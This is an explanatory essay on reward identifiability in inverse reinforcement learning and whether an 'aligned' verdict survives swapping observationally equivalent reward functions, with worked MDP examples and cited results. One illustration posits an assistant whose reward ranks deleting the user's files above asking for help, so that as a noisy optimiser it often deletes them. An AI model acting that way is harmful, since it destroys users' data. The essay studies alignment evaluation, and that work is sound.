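# Does the verdict "aligned" survive swapping one reward function for another that fits the same behaviour?

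## Why behaviour does not settle which reward a system pursues

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as people want. Part of its theory comes from the mathematics of sequential decision-making, in which a reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In that framework, asking whether a system is aligned means comparing R, the reward function that observers ascribe to the system, with H, the human reward function, which represents what people want.

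But observers have to infer R from behaviour, and many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. Sometimes the choice between them doesn't matter, because every candidate leads to the same verdict. But if some candidates count as aligned and others do not, the verdict "aligned" depends as much on which candidate the observer chose as on the system itself.

### States, policies and returns

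The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which can be illustrated with a robot that looks after a single room. At each step the room is in one of two *states*, dirty or clean, and the robot takes one of two *actions*, sweep or wait. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. Here they are all 0 or 1. Sweeping always leaves the room clean, and waiting always leaves it dirty because dust settles within a step. A *policy* is a rule that specifies the robot's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state.

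Suppose H gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the room clean and 0 for every other step. A policy's *return* is the sum of its rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9 and a dirty room at the start, a robot that always sweeps gets a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A robot that sweeps only when the room is dirty gets a reward on every second step, for a return of about 5.3, and one that always waits gets 0. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return from every state. Under H, the only optimal policy is to sweep at every step.

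### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This requires a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an agent turns its reward into a policy. The simplest model is perfect optimisation. Others assume noisy optimisation, in which the agent can take any action but takes better ones more often.

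Inferring a reward, rather than only copying behaviour, can help predict what an agent will do when its circumstances change. Rawat and Rust (2026) give an example from economics in their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data cannot directly show what a cut would do. Economists therefore estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed how people with those preferences would behave under other rates. But a reward that lets one imitate an agent in its present environment may be no use for predicting its behaviour in a changed one, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) explain in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Such predictions may require the specific reward the agent faces.

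Not every application needs to recover the true reward. The largest published one that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Whether the fitted reward is what drivers care about hardly matters if the routes are good, but the accuracy of an inferred reward matters a great deal when the reward itself is being judged.

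### The reward that fits everything

Ng and Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in its modern form in 2000, also found its central difficulty. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent follows its observed policy, Pₐ the matrix when it takes action a in every state, I the identity matrix, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

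(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP)⁻¹R is the return from each state under the observed policy, so the condition means that taking action a for one step and then going back to the policy never increases the return. If R = 0, the left side is 0 for any policy, dynamics or discount factor, and the condition holds. A reward of zero everywhere therefore makes every policy optimal and fits any behaviour.

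Amin and Singh point out that the zero reward remains a solution after any number of experiments in any number of environments. They add that a method guaranteed to recognise zero-reward agents would have to misjudge some others, because an agent with nothing to gain from any action may act exactly like an agent with a real reward. They therefore don't count it as a failure when an inference method gets zero-reward agents wrong. That seems fair when the aim is to recover preferences, but less so when the aim is to judge alignment. A robot whose reward is zero everywhere may sweep all week and then stop, and the record of that week fits a robot with reward H equally well.

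Even if the zero reward is excluded as a degenerate case, another reward fits any agent that has one definite action for each state. This reward is 1 whenever the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise. The agent earns the maximum at every step, so its policy is optimal, and no other policy does as well. The robot in the example would be rewarded for sweeping, whether or not the room ends up clean. Cao and colleagues mention a similar construction in explaining why the problem is ill-posed, an observation they trace to Russell in 1998 and, in control theory, to Kalman in 1964.

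Assuming that an agent optimises noisily rules out the zero reward in most cases. A noisy optimiser with nothing to gain takes all actions equally often, so a robot that sweeps nine times in ten must have some other reward, but its behaviour does not settle which. At the standard noise level, a reward of 2.2 for each step that ends with the room clean produces this behaviour, and so does 2.2 for each step spent sweeping (the figure is the natural logarithm of 9, the odds of sweeping). *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives a general method for finding a reward that reproduces the behaviour of an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in its choices. The method sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it, which requires no knowledge of the agent's goal.

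### When a verdict is invariant

Given a behavioural model, the dynamics and a discount factor, let f map each reward function to the policy the model predicts, which is what an observer would know after watching forever. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *observationally equivalent* if f(R₁) = f(R₂). This relation divides the set of all reward functions into *equivalence classes*, and even complete knowledge of the policy narrows the reward only to a class.

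A verdict is a second function, v, from reward functions to "aligned" or "not aligned". H stays fixed, so v varies with R alone. The verdict is *invariant* if, for all R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies v(R₁) = v(R₂).

Requiring an alignment verdict to be invariant across rewards that fit the same behaviour is a special case of a condition that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) sets out for any use of a learned reward. If the reward is needed only to compute an optimal policy, for example, ambiguity in the data is tolerable as long as any two rewards that the data cannot separate lead to the same result. An alignment verdict is a use with just two possible results. If it is invariant, it can be defined directly on equivalence classes of rewards. If it is not, at least one class contains both an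 aligned reward and a misaligned one. A better algorithm cannot remove this ambiguity, because, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses, it comes from the model and not from any particular estimator. For a single observed system, the verdict v only needs to be constant on the one class that fits its behaviour.

Whether the condition holds depends heavily on what one means by "aligned". Here are three rewards that fit the behaviour of the robot that always sweeps, with two claims one might make about each.

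| Reward function | Optimal policies in this room | Is every optimal policy also optimal under H? | Does it pay for a clean room as such? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step that ends with the room clean | Always sweep | Yes | Yes |
| 1 for each step spent sweeping | Always sweep | Yes | No |
| 0 for every step | All policies | No | No |

The first two rewards give the same verdict on the claim about optimal policies but different verdicts on the claim about cleanliness. No evidence from this room can settle which verdict on cleanliness is right, under any behavioural model, because sweeping and a clean room always go together here and both rewards assign the same value to every step that can occur. If the brush jams and starts to spread dirt, only one of the rewards still favours sweeping.

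A perfect optimiser may have several optimal policies to choose from, so f should return the whole set of them. The zero reward is then not observationally equivalent to the other two. But an observer who watches one robot sees only one policy from the set, and so cannot rule out the zero reward. An evaluator can run the check over every reward consistent with the observed policy, which is a larger collection than an equivalence class. Alternatively, the evaluator can assume, as Skalse and colleagues do in one of their theorems, that the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability. Under that assumption, a robot that never waits cannot have a zero reward, and the claim about optimal policies has the same truth value for every remaining candidate.

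### From people to AI systems

Researchers developed most of this theory to learn about people. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) aim to understand whether and when inverse reinforcement learning can recover a person's true preferences and intentions. Researchers hope that AI systems could one day optimise a reward learned from people, with some guarantee about how far that reward strays from what those people want.

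In that work the unknown reward belongs to a human. In an alignment verdict, H is given and the unknown is R, the AI system's reward. Taking H as given is an idealisation, since anyone who had to infer H from human behaviour would meet the same ambiguity. The definitions still apply, because f does not depend on whether a person or a program produced the policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models to reconstruct the incentives that training with human feedback gave them, and notes the familiar obstacle that infinitely many rewards can rationalise the same behaviour.

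If a program plans by computing returns from an explicit reward function R, an engineer can read R in the code. The developers of a trained neural network know the reward they used in training (in chess, 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), but training produces a policy, which need not contain that reward or any other. For such a network, R is a description that observers adopt because it fits the behaviour. The logarithm recipe shows that such a fit can mean very little, because a language model gives every possible next word fragment some probability and so automatically counts as a noisy optimiser of the logarithms of its own probabilities.

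Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established methodology for reliably attributing goals to such systems. Their experiments give a small example of the difficulty. They instructed GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square in a series of grid mazes. In one maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them passed a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. That preference is compatible with a reward only for reaching the goal, since both routes are optimal under it, but also with a reward that adds a little for keys. In another maze with a useless key, the agent collected it in only 17% of runs, though 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. The moves alone do not show whether the agent has a weak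 reward for keys or a habit with no reward behind it.

Observing an agent in carefully chosen environments could in principle identify its goal, but Arghal and colleagues note that this requires strong assumptions. For example, the agent must maximise its utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models, so they examine the model's internal activations as well as its moves.

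### The order of the test

An evaluator first lists the reward functions that fit the evidence, which differ by changes such as potential shaping (moving reward earlier or later without altering which policies are optimal). The evaluator then needs a definition of "aligned" precise enough to check against every reward on the list in the environment that produced the evidence. It also helps to measure how far each candidate is from H, because a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a near miss from a large one. The evaluator then changes the environment and repeats the check. If the candidates now give different verdicts, observing the system in several environments may eliminate some of them. If they still disagree, the evaluator needs a rule for choosing a verdict. Trained agents and language models come last because the behavioural model is least likely to fit them, and some may run on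 heuristics rather than pursue any reward.

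## Listing the reward functions that fit the same evidence

Infinitely many reward functions fit the same evidence, so an evaluator cannot list them one by one. The evaluator can instead describe them all by finding one that fits and identifying every change to it that leaves the evidence the same. These changes depend on the kind of evidence, because watching an agent act can rule out different reward functions than asking people to compare recordings of it.

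### When evidence is fine enough for its use

A policy is only one kind of evidence about a reward. Skalse and colleagues let f map a reward to any kind of data that an observer might collect in unlimited amounts, such as a ranking of *trajectories* (complete sequences of states and actions). They group rewards that f maps to the same data into equivalence classes, and call this grouping the *invariance partition* of f. Even with unlimited data, a learning algorithm may return any reward in the same class as the true one.

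A use of the reward is also a function, g, with its own partition. As with the alignment verdict, the use is safe if g gives the same result for all rewards with the same value of f, so every class of f lies inside a single class of g. Similarly, a postcode determines someone's county if no postcode area crosses a county border.

If two reward functions give the same value for some quantity, they also give the same value for anything computed from that quantity alone. For example, the *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. Two reward functions with the same Q-function give the same result for any policy, ranking or verdict that depends only on Q. An evaluator who knows that the Q-function leaves the reward too ambiguous for some purpose therefore needn't check the objects derived from it one by one.

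### Potential shaping

The best-known change that leaves behaviour alone is potential shaping. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, with 0 for any terminal state (one in which the episode is over). The new reward for going from s to s′ by action a is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent's reward increases by γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and decreases by Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. Discounting shrinks that decrease to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel.

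An environment with three states shows the effect. From s₀ an agent can go straight to the end for a reward of 0.5, or go to s₁ for 0 and from there to the end for 1. With γ = 0.9 the detour is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it is the better choice. Now let the potential Φ be −10 at s₁ and 0 in the other two states.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to the end | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
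| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9 | −9 |
| s₁ to the end | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10 | 11 |

The detour is now worth −9 + 0.9 × 11 = 0.9, as before. The new rewards look like those of an agent that accepts a heavy loss for a large prize, but the agent makes the same choices here as one that loses nothing on the way. The shaping terms cancel only because they use the same discount factor as the agent.

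The general proof repeats this cancellation along a whole trajectory. Suppose the agent passes through states x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. Shaping adds to its return

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(xₙ) − Φ(xₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(xₙ) − Φ(x₀).

Each term in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes. As n grows, γⁿ goes to 0 while Φ stays bounded, so the total goes to −Φ(x₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from a given state therefore shifts by the same constant, and whichever policy was best remains best. The same argument applied to a state and a first action gives Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s).

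Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) because developers often add training rewards to guide a learning agent. Some well-known failures of that practice came from added rewards that did not have the potential form. The paper also proves that, apart from positive scaling, potential shaping is the only change of this kind that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Any other change may make a suboptimal policy look best. An evaluator who knows the environment has to consider many more changes.

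*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every step of a cycle may carry a positive shaping reward, so it is a misreading of the theorem to think that shaping adds nothing over a cycle. In an environment that never ends, for example, a constant potential of −10 with γ = 0.9 adds −9 + 10 = 1 to the reward at every step. An agent collects this bonus whether or not it goes in circles, and the discounted total is 10 either way. A reward function that appears to reward going in circles may therefore be a shaped copy of one that doesn't.

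Two rewards related by shaping explain the same finished behaviour equally well, but a developer who trained one network on each might get two different policies. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and the same work cautions against assuming equivalence for arbitrary learning rules or for nonlinear function approximation, which includes neural networks.

### Changes that depend on the environment

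If an observer knows the dynamics, averages over next states matter more than the reward for each one. *S′-redistribution* is any change that satisfies, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′)],

where S′ is the random next state and E is the average over it. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases can become 2 in one and 0 in the other. A next state with probability 0 does not enter the average at all, so its reward can be anything. The cleaning robot's two possible rewards, for a clean room and for sweeping, differ by a change of this kind.

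A *mask* frees the reward on a set X of steps and keeps it everywhere else:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) whenever (s, a, s′) is not in X.

A mask of *impossible* steps, those with probability 0, is a special case of S′-redistribution. A mask of *unreachable* steps also includes steps that are possible but start from a state the agent can never reach. If the robot is always locked in one room, its reward for what it would do in the corridor can take any value.

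*Positive scaling* sets R₂ = cR₁ for some c > 0, which is a change of units.

The broadest of these changes keeps only the set of optimal actions. R₂ comes from R₁ by an *optimality-preserving transformation* if some function Ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R₁. Here Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward. To build such an R₂, one chooses Ψ freely, gives each optimal action just enough reward to deliver Ψ(s), and gives every other action any smaller amount. In the three-state example, Ψ(s₀) = 0.9 and Ψ(s₁) = 1 allow the reward for going straight to the end to rise from 0.5 to 0.8 or to fall to −1,000. Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling are all special cases. They also keep the suboptimal actions in each state in the same order, which an optimality-preserving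 transformation need not do. If a third route led from s₀ to the end for 0.3, such a transformation could raise its reward above that of the direct route, as long as both stayed worse than the detour.

### From evidence to class

The table below gives the classes that Skalse and colleagues derived for a known environment and unlimited data. It uses two models of a noisy agent. A *Boltzmann-rational* policy takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the Q-function of an optimal policy and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A *maximum causal entropy* (MCE) policy maximises return plus a bonus for randomness, and has the same exponential form with the bonus included in Q. A *fragment* is a finite stretch of a trajectory, and a whole trajectory begins in a starting state and never stops. In a noisy comparison, the judge sometimes prefers the option with the lower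 return.

| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| The Q-function | S′-redistribution |
| All optimal actions in every state | Optimality-preserving transformations |
| A Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Trajectories from a Boltzmann-rational or MCE policy | Potential shaping, S′-redistribution and a mask of unreachable steps |
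| Trajectories from an optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in the states visited |
| The exact return of each whole trajectory | Potential shaping with potential 0 in all starting states, and a mask of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | A mask of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states, and a mask of unreachable steps |
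| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Always positive scaling and a mask of impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and keeps zero at zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the changes for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus positive scaling; the full class is unknown |
| Preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | The changes for noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, plus positive scaling |

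The result for noisy policies has a short proof. Within a state, the action probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values, so the policy determines Q up to one number per state. Potential shaping accounts for exactly that number, because it lowers every Q-value in state s by Φ(s). Once Q is settled, the average reward of each action follows from

E[R(s, a, S′)] = Q(s, a) − γE[V(S′)],

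where V(S′) is the value of continuing from the next state (for MCE, with the bonus included). Only the spread of that average over the possible next states remains free, and that freedom is S′-redistribution.

Evidence from an optimal agent is less informative because its trajectories leave out the states it avoids. Rewards in those states can vary widely, but not enough to make entering them worthwhile, because the agent would then have done so.

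Some kinds of evidence complement each other. Q-values rule out potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, while exact returns rule out S′-redistribution on the steps an agent can reach but still allow some potential shaping. An observer with both can work out the reward of every reachable step. Most other kinds of evidence have similar ambiguities to each other in a fixed environment, so Skalse and colleagues expect combining them to help less.

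### Planning hidden in the reward

Potential shaping explains why the logarithm of an agent's own action probabilities can serve as its reward. A lemma in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that this logarithm is the true reward shaped with the agent's own value function as the potential. If the robot that sweeps nine times in ten gets a reward of 2.2 for a clean room, both states have a value of about 23, including the bonus for randomness. With γ = 0.9, a constant potential of 23 lowers every reward by 2.3. The reward is then about −0.1 for sweeping and −2.3 for waiting, which are the logarithms of their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1.

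Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) call such rewards myopic in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With a myopic reward, the value of the future is 0 from every state, so an agent that looks only one step ahead behaves exactly like one that plans. We therefore cannot tell from behaviour in a single environment whether a noisy optimiser is optimising for distant outcomes or only for its next action.

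Many researchers assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. This rules out S′-redistribution but usually not potential shaping. The robot has two states and two actions, so such a reward consists of four numbers. The robot's policy provides only two independent probabilities, which leaves two unknowns, the potentials of the two states. Econometricians reached essentially the same result before computer scientists did. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* credits it to Magnac and Thesmar, who in 2002 were studying how much people's choices reveal about their utilities. Restricting the reward to the state and action shortens the list, but may exclude the true reward if it depends on the next state.

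Another common approach is to pick one representative from each class. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maps all the shaped copies of a reward to one standard form, so that a search for a policy that does well under many candidate rewards does not count the same objective twice. This is harmless when all members of the class are equivalent for the task. But the verdict "aligned" may differ between members, and an evaluator who checks only the representative assumes that the verdict holds for the whole class, which is what the test is meant to establish.

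### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

Suppose people compare two fragments with returns G₁ and G₂, and prefer the first with probability

exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)).

They make more mistakes when the returns are close, so the rate of mistakes shows how far apart the returns are. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, isolates the reward of that step. If people prefer the step with probability p, its reward is

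R = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)).

With β = 1, a step that people prefer to nothing 73% of the time has a reward of 1, and one they prefer 88% of the time has a reward of 2. If people never made mistakes, they would prefer either step to nothing every time, so the observer would learn only that both rewards are positive.

The difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure reward of 0.5 and a gamble that yields r or nothing with equal probability. The gamble is the better option if r = 1.2, when its expected reward is 0.6, but not if r = 0.8, when it is 0.4. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes rank r above 0.5 and 0.5 above 0 in both cases, so no number of them would identify the optimal action. Noisy comparisons would identify it. So would asking directly about the gamble, which is why preferences between gambles determine returns up to positive scaling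 and a constant. Of the kinds of evidence in the table, only noiseless comparisons can fail to determine an optimal policy even in the environment that produced them.

Noise gives this advantage only if the mistakes follow the exponential formula exactly and each comparison is repeated often enough to measure p. We must also know β. Otherwise the data determine only the product βR, so multiplying R by any positive constant gives another reward function that fits. Skalse and colleagues note that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the differences in this way.

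### Continuous states and actions

The results so far assume finitely many states and actions, but a robot arm's joint angles vary continuously. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result for MCE agents to general (Borel) state and action spaces, which cover such cases. In their setting the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, T, without discounting, and its bounded reward may depend on the time, the state and the action but not on the next state. A potential-shaping term then has the form

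uₜ(s, a) = ψₜ(s) − E[ψₜ₊₁(S′)], with ψ_{T+1} = 0.

This is the earlier formula, except that the sign of the potential is reversed, the potential may change over time, and the formula averages over next states.

They prove that adding h to the reward leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged exactly when h is a shaping term plus a function that is zero, with probability 1, on every state and action the agent encounters. This function replaces the mask. In a continuous space, an agent may have probability 0 of hitting any particular point, so the reward at a single point can then be anything. If the observer knows the agent's action probabilities in every state, including states the agent never visits, h can only be a shaping term.

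The theorem covers noisy agents but not perfect optimisers, and its reward does not depend on the next state, so S′-redistribution does not arise. Within these limits, the ambiguity is essentially the same in continuous spaces as in finite ones.

### Finite evidence and the wrong row of the table

Because real evidence is finite, the set of rewards that fit it reasonably well is larger than the class in the table. Suppose the cleaning robot sweeps on all 20 observed steps. A robot that sweeps nine times in ten would produce that record with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The record is therefore compatible with a reward of 2.2 for a clean room and with any larger reward. An evaluator who concluded that the robot always sweeps would exclude the smaller reward without good reason.

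More data reduces only part of the uncertainty about the reward. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better when the dynamics are deterministic and the model is right. Their measure of error ignores directions that leave behaviour unchanged, such as potential shaping, and more demonstrations never reduce the uncertainty along those directions. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much information a data set of a given size contains for each kind of evidence in their table.

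Using a class of reward functions that belongs to another kind of evidence can make the list too long or too short. If the list is too long, the verdict may look unstable even though the evidence settles it. In the three-state example, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes the detour about 60% of the time when the direct route pays 0.5, and about 52% of the time when it pays 0.8. An evaluator can use those frequencies to tell the two rewards apart, but one who records only that the detour is the better action, and uses the class for optimal actions, keeps both rewards on the list.

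A list that is too short is more dangerous, since it may make the verdict look stable by leaving out the rewards that would change it. This can happen when people comparing fragments always agree but the evaluator applies the formula for noisy comparisons. With p = 1 the formula has no finite answer, so the number a learning algorithm reports depends on its settings rather than on anyone's preferences. It can also happen when the evaluator has trajectories but uses the class for a complete policy, which leaves out every reward that differs only in places the agent never reached. The zero reward is also usually left out if the evaluator has seen one optimal policy but uses the class for all optimal actions. A wrong behavioural model can also give the wrong list.

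An evaluator who is unsure which kind of evidence they have can combine the candidate lists and check the verdict for every reward function on the combined list. If the verdict is the same for every reward function, it is also the same for all those on the correct list, provided that list was included.

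## Choosing a definition of "aligned" and testing it in one environment

People who call a system aligned may mean its reward, its policy or its motives, and these claims need different evidence. The table below shows whether each of six definitions gives an invariant verdict for an agent in one known environment. The evidence is the complete policy of a noisy optimiser (Boltzmann-rational or MCE), every optimal action in every state, or a single optimal policy, which may leave out some optimal actions. The results assume that H favours some policies over others.

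| Definition | Claim | Noisy policy | All optimal actions | One optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical reward | R = H | No | No | No |
| Same order | R and H rank all policies identically | Yes | No, except with one state and two actions | No |
| Same optimum | R and H have the same optimal policies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aligned set | Every optimal policy for R is also optimal for H | Yes | Yes | No |
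| Good enough policy | The policy loses at most a set amount by H | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final value | The system values a given thing for its own sake | No | No | No |

For a perfect optimiser, the first five definitions run from strictest to loosest. Identical rewards rank policies identically, and rewards that rank policies identically have the same optimal policies. The same-optimum and aligned-set definitions differ only when H has ties. If people don't mind which of two routes a delivery robot takes, but the robot's reward favours one, that reward has fewer optimal policies than H and fails the same-optimum definition. It still belongs to the aligned set, because every policy the robot might choose is optimal for H.

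### From identical rewards to identical rankings

In the three-state example, the shaped copy of the original reward H leads to the same choices as H but does not equal it. As Brown, Schneider and colleagues point out in *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), finding a state where the robot's reward differs from the human's does not show that the robot is misaligned.

An evaluator could fix the definition by ignoring differences that come from potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. This gives the same-order definition, because two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when these three changes turn one into the other (Skalse and Abate, Theorem 26).

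Shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling all preserve the ordering of policies. Shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting state, S′-redistribution adds nothing, and positive scaling multiplies all returns by the same number. To show that only combinations of these changes preserve the ordering, write a policy's return as a sum over all possible steps, where each term is the step's reward times the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take it. These counts don't depend on the reward, so the return is linear in them. The counts that policies can produce form a convex set, and two linear functions order such a set identically only if they differ by a positive factor and a constant. Shaping and S′-redistribution account for every change to the reward that adds the same constant to all returns.

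The rewards that fit a noisy optimiser's policy differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution, so they all rank policies identically. Either all of them match H's ranking or none does (Corollary 48). The corollary also covers the same-optimum definition, because the ranking determines which policies are best.

A perfect optimiser's behaviour reveals less about its reward. By Theorem 27, two rewards have the same optimal policies exactly when they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. These are the only changes that an observer who knows every optimal action cannot rule out, so the same-optimum verdict is invariant. The same-order verdict can change, because by Proposition 49 every environment has two rewards with the same optimal policies but different rankings, unless it has only one state and two actions. In that case there is only one comparison to make, and the optimal action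 determines the result.

In a few other cases, the optimal actions determine the whole ranking. For example, if an environment has one state and three actions, and two of the actions are optimal, the third must be worse than both. Usually, though, evidence of optimal actions can refute a same-order claim but not confirm it. If the agent's optimal actions differ from those for H, no reward that fits them can rank policies as H does. If they are the same, H fits the evidence, but so do rewards that rank policies differently.

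The same asymmetry affects the same-optimum and aligned-set definitions when the observer sees only one optimal policy. If that policy is suboptimal for H, every reward that explains it is misaligned. If it is optimal for H, the zero reward explains it as well as H does, so the evaluator cannot conclude that the agent is aligned without assuming more about the agent.

These results also assume the right behavioural model. Skalse and Abate found that if an evaluator applies the Boltzmann model with the wrong β, the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly, because the error changes only the reward's scale. No other mistake about a Boltzmann-rational agent is always harmless to the ranking. The inferred optimum is less sensitive to mistakes, since it is correct for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. For example, suppose an agent with one state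 and three actions takes the best action 60% of the time, the second-best 10% and the worst 30%. An evaluator using the Boltzmann model would identify the best action but put the other two in the wrong order.

### The same best action with the rest reversed

Suppose an assistant program has the same three options at every step: finish a task, stop and ask for help, or delete the user's files. The human reward for these actions is H = (1, 0.9, −10), and the program's reward is R = (1, −10, 0.9). Finishing the task is the only optimal action under both, so the program is aligned by the same-optimum definition. It is not aligned by the same-order definition, because R ranks deleting files above asking for help.

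If the program is a perfect optimiser, it always finishes the task, so rewards H and R produce the same behaviour unless finishing becomes impossible. A noisy optimiser behaves differently under the two rewards from the start. With reward H, a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 finishes the task 52.5% of the time, asks for help 47.5% of the time and deletes files about once in 100,000 steps. With reward R, it deletes files 47.5% of the time.

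| Agent's reward | Same optimum as H? | Same order as H? | Average human reward per step, perfect optimiser | Average human reward per step, noisy optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9, −10) | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.95 |
| (1, −10, 0.9) | Yes | No | 1 | −4.2 |
| (0.01, 0.009, −0.1) | Yes | Yes | 1 | −2.4 |

The reward function in the last row is H divided by 100. It ranks all policies as H does, but the differences between its rewards are so small compared with the noise that the agent deletes files 31% of the time. The same-order definition ignores scale, so an agent can meet it and still behave badly. Having the same optimum as H is enough to guarantee good behaviour from a perfect optimiser in a fixed environment, but neither definition is enough for a noisy optimiser, so the evaluator also has to check how well the policy performs.

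### Scoring the policy

Brown and colleagues call a policy π *ε-value aligned* if, in every state s,

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε,

where V\*(s) is the highest expected return by H from that state and V^π(s) is the policy's own expected return by H. The cleaning robot that always sweeps meets this condition with ε = 0. A robot that sweeps nine times in ten has an expected return of 9 instead of 10, so it meets it with ε = 1. A robot that sweeps only when the room is dirty does worst from a clean room, where it loses about 5.3.

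This condition does not include R, so once the policy is known, swapping one reward that explains it for another cannot change the verdict. The observer needs the whole policy, though, because the condition applies to every state, including those the agent never enters. With trajectories alone, the observer can judge only how well the policy does from its usual starting states.

H must also be fixed in advance. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that people can call almost any harmful consequence "unintended" afterwards if nobody has specified the intention independently. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It might have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time, but someone judging it by eventual harm could call it misaligned decades later. Scoring a policy by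 its expected return avoids this problem, because an unlucky outcome does not count against a policy that took a reasonable risk.

The definition's weakness is that a score in one environment does not predict a score in another. The robot rewarded for sweeping and the robot rewarded for clean rooms both score perfectly here. The aligned-set definition connects the score to the reward. If every optimal policy for R is also optimal for H, a perfect optimiser of R loses nothing as measured by H, whichever of those policies it picks. To apply this definition, the evaluator has to find out whether R belongs to the set.

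### Testing for membership of the aligned set

Brown and colleagues wanted a "driver's test" for robots, a short set of questions that a person could put to any robot to verify that it is aligned. Their exact tests assume that the robot is a perfect optimiser and that its reward is a weighted sum of features known to both sides, such as the colours of the squares it visits. Let w′ be the list of the robot's weights. Let φ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows an optimal policy for H. For every state s, every action a that is optimal for H there and every action b that is not, the test requires

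w′ · (φ(s, a) − φ(s, b)) > 0.

Each good action must be worth more than each bad one by the robot's own weights. The condition for a single policy to be optimal is the same but with ≥ instead of >, so it is also satisfied by the zero reward and by rewards under which a good action and a bad one tie. The strict inequality excludes both. The tester calculates the differences in features once, discards any that add no information, and can then test any number of robots without working out their policies.

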